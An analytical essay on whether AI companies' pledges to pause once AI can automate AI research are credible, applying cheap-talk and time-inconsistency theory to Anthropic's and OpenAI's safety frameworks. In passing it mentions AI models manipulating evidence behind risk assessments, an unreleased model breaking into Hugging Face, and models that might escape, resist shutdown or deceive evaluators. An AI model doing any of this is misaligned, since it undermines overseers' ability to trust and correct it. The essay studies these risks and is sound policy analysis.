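# Can Voluntary Pledges to Pause at Automated AI Research Be Believed?

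## What the pledges say and what makes a promise credible

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards it will put in place for dangerous capabilities in its models. Some frameworks also contain a pause pledge, which is a promise to stop or delay the training, release or internal use of a model if a stated condition is met. One such condition is that AI systems can do much of the work of AI research. The companies wrote these promises and can rewrite them, which is a large part of why people disagree about how much to trust them.

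### Why automated AI research became a place to stop

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. That work includes thinking of a change to how a model learns, writing the code, running an experiment, reading the results and deciding what to try next. A model that does these things well lets its developer finish the next model sooner, and the next model, being better, takes over more of the work on the one after it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build theirs.

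The loop will not necessarily run away, because experiments still take time and chips. In its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic cautions that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Still, the loop seems to have started. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and concluded that the company in one year had made roughly as much progress as historically took two, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times'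 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The most obvious worry is that if AI shortens the gap between models, safety tests will fall further behind. Testers need weeks or months to find out what a model can do, and engineers need time to build defences. Anthropic (2026) reported that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were already available by the time the studies ended. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic also warned investors that AI could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to develop, test and install safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

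Anthropic argues that a speed-up in AI research could also very quickly bring on every other threat it lists, from novel chemical and biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems.

Automated AI research could also weaken human oversight. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger in its own right because it could "create new challenges for human control of AI systems" (*Preparedness Framework*). Anthropic has described one way this might happen. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the people deciding whether to continue depend on evidence that those same systems helped produce and might have manipulated. This is a reason to pause while people can still check the evidence themselves. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic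 warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

### The if-then form, from the first policy to Seoul

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the published texts. Anthropic released the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. The company had to write rules for dangers that did not exist yet, so it made a conditional promise. It names a capability, tests its models for it, and states which safeguards it must have ready once a model shows that capability. The last step creates the pause, because a model has to wait if its safeguards are not ready.

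For example, Anthropic promised to apply stricter protections, which it labelled AI Safety Level 3, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. These included classifiers, which are programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic switched these protections on in May 2025. It left the higher levels, meant for models several generations away, largely undefined.

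Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in Version 3.0 (February 2026).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish such frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

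The tables in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* give a rough count of pause pledges about AI research among the twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025. Eight set conditions for halting development, and six listed automated AI research among the dangers they covered. Only five did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft. Anthropic rewrote its terms two months later.

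### What five developers now promise

Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force on 12 November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined Anthropic's obligations under it. By then, Anthropic had told investors that it was considering another update.

OpenAI introduced the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 it added a separate document on its legal duties, which described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later it announced a rewrite of the framework. By then one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, looked likely to reach the framework's highest danger level for hacking. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after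 the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company said most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published that rewrite by December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the April 2025 framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, described new practices, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The April 2025 version is therefore the one to read, although OpenAI considers it out of date.

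The table shows what each developer promises at its AI research threshold, which is the level of AI research ability, or of AI-caused speed-up, at which the pledge takes effect. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use the texts that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared in December 2025 and do not reflect any later revisions.

| Developer | Framework and date | Promised action at the AI research threshold | Duty to halt or delay |
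|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Security research, logging and monitoring of its own AI development, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review | Delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | At the High level, security controls during development and safeguards before release; at the Critical level, safeguards during development too | Halt development if safeguards are inadequate |
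| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, as of December 2025 | Added security for the model's weights and safeguards on deployment | General conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Nothing; the framework has no AI research threshold | None for AI research; the promise to stop development covers cyber, chemical and biological risks |
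| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Nothing specific to AI research | None for development; conditions for halting deployment only |

Anthropic keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list includes making a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

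Anthropic's promise to delay is in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This wording does not require a developer to delay if a rival is level with it. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified on its policy page in April 2026 that it remains free to do so, but every company already has that freedom. Anthropic also concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions hold.

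On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner reports that the company was still evaluating the implications. Part of the work due at the threshold was already complete. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic dates its automated system for attacking its own safeguards to 6 October. The company had aimed to make the system at least as good at finding holes as all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programme combined.

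Twenty days after the filing, Amodei published an essay announcing a further pledge, outside the RSP. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on upcoming models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In the same essay he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's pledge is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommended. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for laws that would set speed limits on full recursive self-improvement.

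OpenAI's promise is stronger on paper, because the passages that set the duty make no exception for a developer that is level with its rivals. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis of the April 2025 text, found that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at that level. Reaching Critical also does not rule out a release. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September 2026, for hacking rather than for AI research, it presented the designation together with stronger safeguards for the model's release.

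### Four ideas about promises

Economists and game theorists have a small vocabulary for judging promises, and most of the argument over pause pledges draws on it.

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it at the time. Suppose a man selling a used car says the last owner drove it gently. He would say so whether or not it was true, so the buyer learns little. Cheap talk can still inform when both sides want the same thing. For example, a friend who texts that she is waiting at the north entrance has no reason to lie.

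Time inconsistency arises when a plan that is best for someone when they announce it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, parents who warn their children that one more fight will end the holiday may mean it. But when the children fight again, the hotel is already paid for, and going home would punish the parents too.

A commitment device penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. For example, someone trying to give up smoking hands a friend 500 dollars, with instructions to give the money away if they smoke even one cigarette. The smoker wants to smoke as much as before, but would now lose the 500 dollars by doing so.

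A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because it requires a sacrifice that someone without those intentions would not make. A landlord has more reason to believe a tenant who says he will stay for years if the tenant also fits a new kitchen at his own expense, since a tenant who planned to leave in spring would be unlikely to do so.

A simple inequality connects the four. Let *G* be what a company gains by going ahead in spite of its pledge, and *S* what breaking its word would cost it in its own eyes. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders find out, and *L* what the company then loses in customers, staff or fines. It keeps the pledge when

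$$G < S + pL$$

When a promise is cheap talk, the listener cannot judge *S*, and *pL* is close to zero. Time inconsistency means that *G* is small when the promise is made and large when it falls due. A commitment device raises *L* or removes the choice altogether, while a costly signal gives the listener some evidence about *S*. Detection matters so much because *L* is multiplied by *p*, so a loss of 10 billion dollars with a one-in-ten chance of discovery counts for only 1 billion in the decision.

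### Sincere, lasting, visible

People who ask whether a pause pledge is credible may be asking whether the company means it, whether the company will still want to keep it later, or whether outsiders could tell if the company broke it. The answers can differ for the same pledge.

It is hard to tell from a pledge's text whether a company is sincere. When Anthropic removed its general pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They preferred candour about constraints to a commitment that the company would not follow in practice. On that view, a weaker pledge can be more sincere than a stronger one. Conduct that requires a company to give something up would be better evidence of sincerity.

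A sincere company can still change its mind, and a promise about automated AI research is unusually hard to keep. A model's ability to help with biological weapons earns its developer next to nothing, so the developer loses little by guarding against it beyond the cost of the safeguards. But the developer badly wants a model that can do AI research. *G* therefore rises sharply just when the pledge takes effect, and it rises further if a rival is close behind. The frameworks contain few commitment devices to offset this. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can propose changes to the RSP. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, so outsiders can see a change but cannot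 block it.

Whether outsiders could detect a breach depends partly on how the pledge is worded. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead, and an outsider can hardly prove what a company believed. The RSP provides for outside review of risk reports at the AI research threshold, an annual outside check on procedure and a channel for staff to report violations. Williams and Freund nonetheless judged that the transparency measures in version 3.0 rest largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The 14-day wait is a much clearer promise, because anyone with the right records could count the days. But those records are inside the company, and a customer or rival could not tell whether Anthropic had waited two weeks or used the model to develop its successor on the first night.

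## The case that the pledges are cheap talk

People who dismiss pause pledges argue that nothing will hold a company to its word when a pause is due, though few accuse the companies of lying. Even METR, the evaluation group that proposed the idea, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that voluntary commitments would be insufficient to contain the risk of an AI catastrophe, though it expected good policies, widely adopted, to reduce that risk significantly.

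Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, said that as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something safe and expensive reneged "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he allowed was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google with an ethics board, a promise that Yudkowsky says Google then broke. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post of April 2026. Yudkowsky did not list the cases, so his claim is closer to a strong suspicion than to a count.

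Sceptics argue that a company's incentives change as it nears the threshold, that it judges its own compliance, that the pledge's wording leaves it discretion, and that it wants what it has promised to pause.

### Four grounds for doubt

A company has most to gain by breaking a pledge just when it is supposed to keep it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping the company's general promise to pause by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sceptics thought the promise was meant for exactly that situation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objected that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. The technology blog Tech Trenches, in its December 2026 essay *Same Song, New Ticker*, cites Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company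 warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

The same essay asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that a pause had happened. When the company announced a six-week delay to its next training run, outsiders had never seen the original date. The author accepts that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company still controls the dates and decides when its safety work is finished. He has a similar objection to the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research on its successors. The days are easy to count, but safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Amodei wrote that an outside evaluator could judge that distinction, but according to Tech Trenches, he did not say that anyone would check the 14 days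 or publish a log of which jobs used the model. Arguing for legislation, Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and the blog applies that sentence to Amodei's own experiment.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted a month after the first RSP appeared, Siméon Campos (simeon_c, 2023) complained that the policies used words where other dangerous industries use numbers. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a model at one of its danger levels could escape and survive on its own. Campos pointed out that this might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did escape and survive, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck. He contrasted Anthropic's wording with the American nuclear regulator's requirement that reactor designs meet a theoretical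 limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years.

Campos objected most strongly to the competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its pledge if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards. He called it the "white knight clause" and thought it nullified commitments, because every developer believes itself to be one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would each say they had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He acknowledged that Anthropic's first policy contained only a weakened version of the clause. He wanted an independent body to choose risk experts and forecasters without conflicts of interest, who would estimate the danger and publish their methods. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he too thought the policies insufficient, but he disagreed about their political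 effect because he expected them to make stronger regulation easier to pass later.

Some of the ambiguity lies in the word "commitment" itself. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded to critics that no version of the RSP had made clear what the word meant in a document that the company expected to amend. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should say it is "intending" to do things. OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026 leaves at least as much room for interpretation. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but according to Tech Trenches it named no numerical threshold, no timeline and no body to enforce the promise.

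The remaining objection is that a company badly wants the automated research it has promised to pause. Holden Karnofsky pressed for the 2026 rewrite from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads him as saying that the company should not slow down merely because it cannot protect a model from theft, even if that model has passed the highest AI research threshold. Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, dismissed the company's June 2026 talk of an industry slowdown as "cost-free" rhetoric, "perfectly timed for the IPO". Tech Trenches lists warnings from Anthropic that fell close to product launches or fundraising, though the author admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. The timing is also weak evidence, because almost any warning from a company that releases models every few weeks will fall close to a launch.

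### What listeners can learn from cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that even a promise that carries no penalty for lying can be informative. In their main example, an employer must give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally wants the job that suits her ability, because she would be bored by one that is too easy and overwhelmed by one that is too hard, she has no reason to lie about her ability. But if she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing.

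Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for a statement about what someone plans to do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to follow through. If Susan and a friend want to eat together and she tells the friend which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests.

A pause pledge fails the first test, because a company that plans to press on would also like regulators, recruits and rivals to believe it will stop. Whether it passes the second depends on what the rivals do and what the company wants. Farrell and Rabin compare two games that show why:

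- In the prisoner's dilemma, two partners each choose high or low effort. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Slacking always pays 1 more, so a promise to work hard changes nothing.
- In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag and 7 each if both catch rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who expects company therefore wants to keep a promise to hunt stag. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would make the same promise, since 8 is better than 7.

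Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would still help players in a stag hunt. The sceptics in effect treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by carrying on while its rival waits. If the leading companies would all prefer to wait together, the race is closer to a stag hunt, and their statements could do more to help them coordinate.

In most real cases, the preferences of speaker and listener neither fully agree nor fully conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker who wants to exaggerate somewhat can still convey information, but only in coarse categories. The more similar the two sides' preferences are, the more detail the speaker can convey.

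Suppose, for illustration, that a company's real caution lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The company knows its level and wants outsiders to think it is 10 points higher, but not much higher than that, because investors would then expect long halts. If it gave an exact figure, outsiders would subtract 10, so it would add another 10, and outsiders would soon learn nothing from the figure.

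Two vague labels can work better. Suppose companies below 30 call themselves "fairly cautious" and companies above 30 call themselves "very cautious". Outsiders assume each company is at the average for its label, which is 15 or 65. A company at 20 wants outsiders to think it is at 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, it chooses the honest label. A company at exactly 30 wants outsiders to think it is at 40, which is 25 points from either average, so it has no preference between the labels, and this is why the dividing line falls at 30. If companies want to exaggerate by *b* points, the line falls at 50 − 2*b*. When *b* reaches 25, the line is at zero, so every company uses the same label and outsiders learn nothing from it.

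Vague wording does not prove that a pledge is empty, since precise wording might be even less believable. An outsider may reasonably conclude that a developer with an AI research threshold worries more about automated research than a developer without one, but still does not know whether either would stop.

### How an honest promise can fail

A company could convince everyone that it is sincere and still break its pledge. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how this happens to governments. Suppose a government wants to keep a flood plain free of houses and announces that it will not pay for dams there. People know that once houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Similarly, once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and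 let everyone use it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. It also doesn't require a conflict of interest between the government and the public. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that their result was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

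A simplified version of their mathematics shows where the plan goes wrong. Let *z* be how strictly a company will pause later, *x* what other people do now because they expect that pause, and *W* the company's overall benefit. When the company makes its plan, the effect of a stricter pause is

$$\frac{dW}{dz}=\frac{\partial W}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dz}+\frac{\partial W}{\partial z}$$

The first term is the value of other people's trust. Engineers may join the company, and legislators may hold off, because they expect it to pause. The second term is the direct effect of pausing. By the time the pledge falls due, the engineers have joined and the legislators have waited, so *x* no longer changes and the first term disappears. This leaves only the direct effect, which may be a large loss for the company.

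Cheap talk and time inconsistency are different charges. If a pledge is cheap talk, listeners cannot learn the company's intentions from it. If it is time-inconsistent, the company may abandon the plan even if it described its intentions truthfully. A costly signal can help listeners tell a sincere company from an insincere one, but keeping the sincere company to its plan once the incentives change requires a commitment device. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. They suggest a two-year delay before new rules take effect. Anthropic, by contrast, can publish a new version of its RSP on the day it takes effect.

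### An example with numbers

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a company gains *R* = 40 now from a pledge that people believe. If it pauses when it reaches the threshold, it gains *B* = 15, perhaps by avoiding an accident, and loses *C* = 50 in sales and competitive position.

The advantages that *R* represents are real, although nobody has measured them. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, although he thought Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, saying the company had meant its policy to make similar laws more likely.

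At the start, making the pledge and keeping it is worth 40 + 15 − 50 = 5 to the company, which is better than making no pledge. But once the company has received *R*, the 40, keeping the pledge is worth 15 − 50 = −35 and going ahead is worth 0, so it goes ahead. If listeners expect this, they will not believe the pledge, and the company will get 0 instead of 5. Even a selfish company could therefore gain from a way to bind itself to its pledge.

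Now suppose that breaking the pledge costs the company a penalty *P* = 60 if outsiders detect it, which happens with probability *d*. The company keeps its pledge only if

$$dP \ge C-B$$

Here *C* − *B* is the gain from going ahead, which the previous section called *G*. The letters *d* and *P* play the parts of *p* and *L*, and the company attaches no value to keeping its word for its own sake. The result depends heavily on the cost of pausing:

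| Cost of pausing, *C* | Gain from going ahead, *C* − *B* | Chance of detection that makes the company keep its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 50, as first expected | 35 | About 0.58 or more |
| 80, near the threshold | 65 | None is high enough |
| 10, if rivals also pause | −5 | Any, even zero |

When *C* is 80, the company breaks its pledge even if it is certain to be caught, because the penalty of 60 is smaller than the gain of 65. With a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least 130. When rivals also pause and *C* falls to 10, the company gains 5 by pausing, so it keeps its pledge without the threat of a penalty.

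The case of *C* = 80 also shows how hard it is to tell the two charges apart from outside. Making the pledge and keeping it is then worth 40 + 15 − 80 = −25, so a company that foresaw this cost would have pledged only if it planned to break the pledge, which makes its pledge cheap talk. Another company might honestly have expected a cost of 50 and then faced 80, but it would look the same to outsiders when it broke its pledge.

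The sceptics' four objections all bear on this inequality. Close competition and the company's own desire for automated research raise *C*, while self-assessment lowers *d*. Vague wording lowers *d* further, because outsiders might see everything the company did and still be unable to call it a breach. A company that can rewrite its pledge in advance may also escape most of *P*, because it then breaks no rule in force. The remaining penalty is the anger of people who relied on the old text. Mowshowitz thinks this anger was always the enforcement mechanism.

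### What the model leaves out

People sometimes keep promises that they would gain by breaking. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for purely selfish players, and take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. If a company's leaders would count breaking a promise as a loss of 10, the required chance of detection in the first row of the table falls from about 0.58 to 0.42. Students in a laboratory are a poor guide to how a company with billions of dollars at stake will behave, but Mowshowitz does not deny that Anthropic cares about safety. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

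Sincere concern can also work against a pause. Leaders who believe their rivals are more reckless may think that stopping would make the world more dangerous. For them, *C* includes that danger as well as the lost money, so the most conscientious people in a company might be among the hardest to persuade to stop.

The model also considers only one pledge, but companies make many promises to the same people. If breaking one pledge meant that nobody believed the next, a company would lose another 40. That is more than the 35 it gains by going ahead when *C* is 50, so it would keep its word without any other penalty, provided that outsiders were sure to notice and that it valued the later 40 in full. But a company that expects automated AI research to give the leader a lasting advantage might not care whether anyone believes its promises after it passes the threshold. Listeners may also forget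 the earlier breach. Mowshowitz compares the RSP with the earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, a critic whom he quotes, recalls that Anthropic employees offered him that promise in 2022 as a reason to worry less. Bloom says that after the company abandoned the promise, the RSP replaced it as the reason for trust.

People within a company may also disagree about what it has promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. He also says that Karnofsky had always described it as a weaker kind of commitment. If both accounts are right, some staff sincerely made a promise that others never thought binding, and whether the company paused would depend on who had the authority to decide when it reached the threshold.

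Finally, nobody knows *C* in advance. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant wrote that it would have been fairly easy to argue beforehand that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would not hurt revenue, but much harder to argue the same about stopping all work on better models. Another participant agreed that the consequences of a pause were very uncertain but doubted that the alternatives were any better.

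Given this uncertainty, we can only estimate how likely the company is to keep its pledge. Suppose *C* is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80, and outsiders would detect a breach three times in four. The expected penalty is then 45, while the gain from going ahead is 5, 35 or 65. The company keeps its pledge in two cases out of three and breaks it when *C* is 80, where it would lose the most by pausing.

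## The case that conditional scaling policies are pauses done right

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first RSP, Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that such policies were the best way he knew to make AI companies stop. He disclosed at the start that he worked for Anthropic as a research scientist and had helped draft its RSP.

Under Hubinger's plan, companies write the first rules, and governments make them compulsory before any company has to bear the full cost of obeying them. The plan therefore does not depend on a voluntary pledge surviving once pausing becomes expensive, which the sceptics doubt.

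### A trigger, a way to resume, and then a law

Hubinger called the if-then form evaluation-gated scaling, where scaling means building more capable models. He distinguished two kinds of evaluation. Capabilities evaluations test whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself and surviving without human help. Hubinger thought careful engineers could already run these reliably. Safety evaluations test whether a model would ever try, for example by arguing against being shut down, and nobody knew how to run those reliably.

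He then described one way that things could go well, while adding that he did not expect it to happen by default:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet stated targets for safety and security.
2. While models are fairly weak, capabilities evaluations do most of the work, by showing that a model could not take over even if it tried.
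3. For stronger models, the policies openly leave a blank, because nobody knows what evidence would show that such a model is safe.
4. Governments see the system in place and base binding regulation on it.
5. Researchers learn to understand the inside of a model well enough to rule out that it is deceiving them, and governments make this check compulsory.
6. A company whose model might be capable of a takeover either passes the check or stays stopped, which pushes its resources from scaling into research on how models work.

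Hubinger mainly objected that campaigns for an immediate pause did not say what would end it. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition for resuming in mind, so they should ask companies and governments to write it into an RSP. Even people who want a complete stop could ask for a condition that is almost impossible to meet.

He also claimed that nobody really supported the six-month pause proposed in an open letter earlier that year. One reader replied that they supported it. Hubinger asked when that pause would end, and the reader conceded that the answer might look much like an RSP, but still wanted companies to wait until the world had agreed on one. Another reader wanted to resume once scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction. This reader thought a call for a pause had to stay vague because nobody could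 yet turn that condition into a test.

Hubinger expected conditional pauses to win support more easily because companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have. People who doubt that current methods will ever produce dangerous AI can also agree to a conditional pause, because if they are right, it will never take effect. He thought early successes would build influence, just as American presidents who win one vote in Congress find the next easier to win. And if 80% of companies had accepted a standard while the other 20% continued without it, governments would have an obvious remedy.

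But companies sign readily because they don't have to pause until later, and that delay also makes their promises time-inconsistent. Hubinger's plan therefore needs the law to take effect after companies sign and before they reach the threshold. Rivals would then have to pause too, which was enough to make the company in the previous section's example keep its pledge. Otherwise, companies will have only their voluntary pledges to hold them back when they reach the threshold.

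### What the defenders said the policies could not do

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought regulation was still needed because some companies would never adopt RSPs, nobody would oversee them adequately, and the public should demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder to pass.

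Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk from AI tenfold. One reader found this hard to believe, expecting even a strong international treaty to reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano answered that his figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, another discussion from 2023, agreed with most of his post but thought a fivefold reduction more plausible. Neither estimate is much evidence of what a company's voluntary pledge achieves alone. Christiano also accepted that a tenfold cut could leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction.

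He thought a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that included chip production would reduce risk more than RSPs, but would require large sacrifices and be politically difficult. A pause on large training runs in the West alone might help less or even backfire, because chips would keep accumulating, allowing a later burst of progress, and development might move to countries with laxer rules.

Holden Karnofsky took a similar position in his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*. At the time he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause immediately, under regulation, possibly for decades. He was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigners might get. For example, a ban on large training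 runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended.

Karnofsky saw RSPs as a compromise that people with very different views could accept. Some found the dangers far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and some cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. All of them might agree that certain test results would justify stopping. He thought regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves.

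METR, then called ARC Evals, addressed the possibility that careful companies would stop while careless ones went ahead by suggesting a competitor clause with conditions. A developer could continue scaling only after trying every other way to prevent the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Having to admit this would make the clause embarrassing to use, and the warning might alarm a government enough to act.

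### The objections of 2023

Akash Wasil called Hubinger's post the clearest account of RSPs so far but feared that it would make policymakers think too highly of RSPs. He wanted companies to name their tests and say in advance at which score they would stop, which safeguards they would then use, and why those should work. Instead he saw a promise to work out the hard parts later. Another participant replied that Anthropic had not been reckless, because nobody knew how to write the policy Wasil wanted. Wasil answered that companies should then tell governments this plainly and say that the world might need to pause for decades.

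METR accepted part of this criticism. In late October 2023, it edited its founding statement after readers worried that it seemed to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. In a discussion of the statement, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, one participant also objected that METR's hope for "strong, practical, field-tested RSPs" seemed designed to create a false sense of security.

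Critics also doubted that a company would ever stop. When Wasil complained that Anthropic's RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", although he thought the resulting safeguards insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe. He pointed to a sentence in bold that committed Anthropic to pause whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Another critic was unimpressed because most of the conditions then in force concerned computer security. Anthropic could meet those conditions whatever its models did, and then continue scaling. The RSP did at least require the conditions to be met first, so a company that trained a dangerous model before meeting them would have to wait.

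Joe Collman, another critic, warned that people worried about safety might accept a policy because they thought it implied a later pause, and that when the time came the companies might read it differently and press ahead. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said it was why he wanted more public scrutiny. Collman also proposed that each company publish one policy for acting alone and a stricter one for acting under an agreement with others. Hubinger thought that American competition law currently made this impossible. Anthropic's current RSP does something similar, with separate lists for Anthropic and for the industry.

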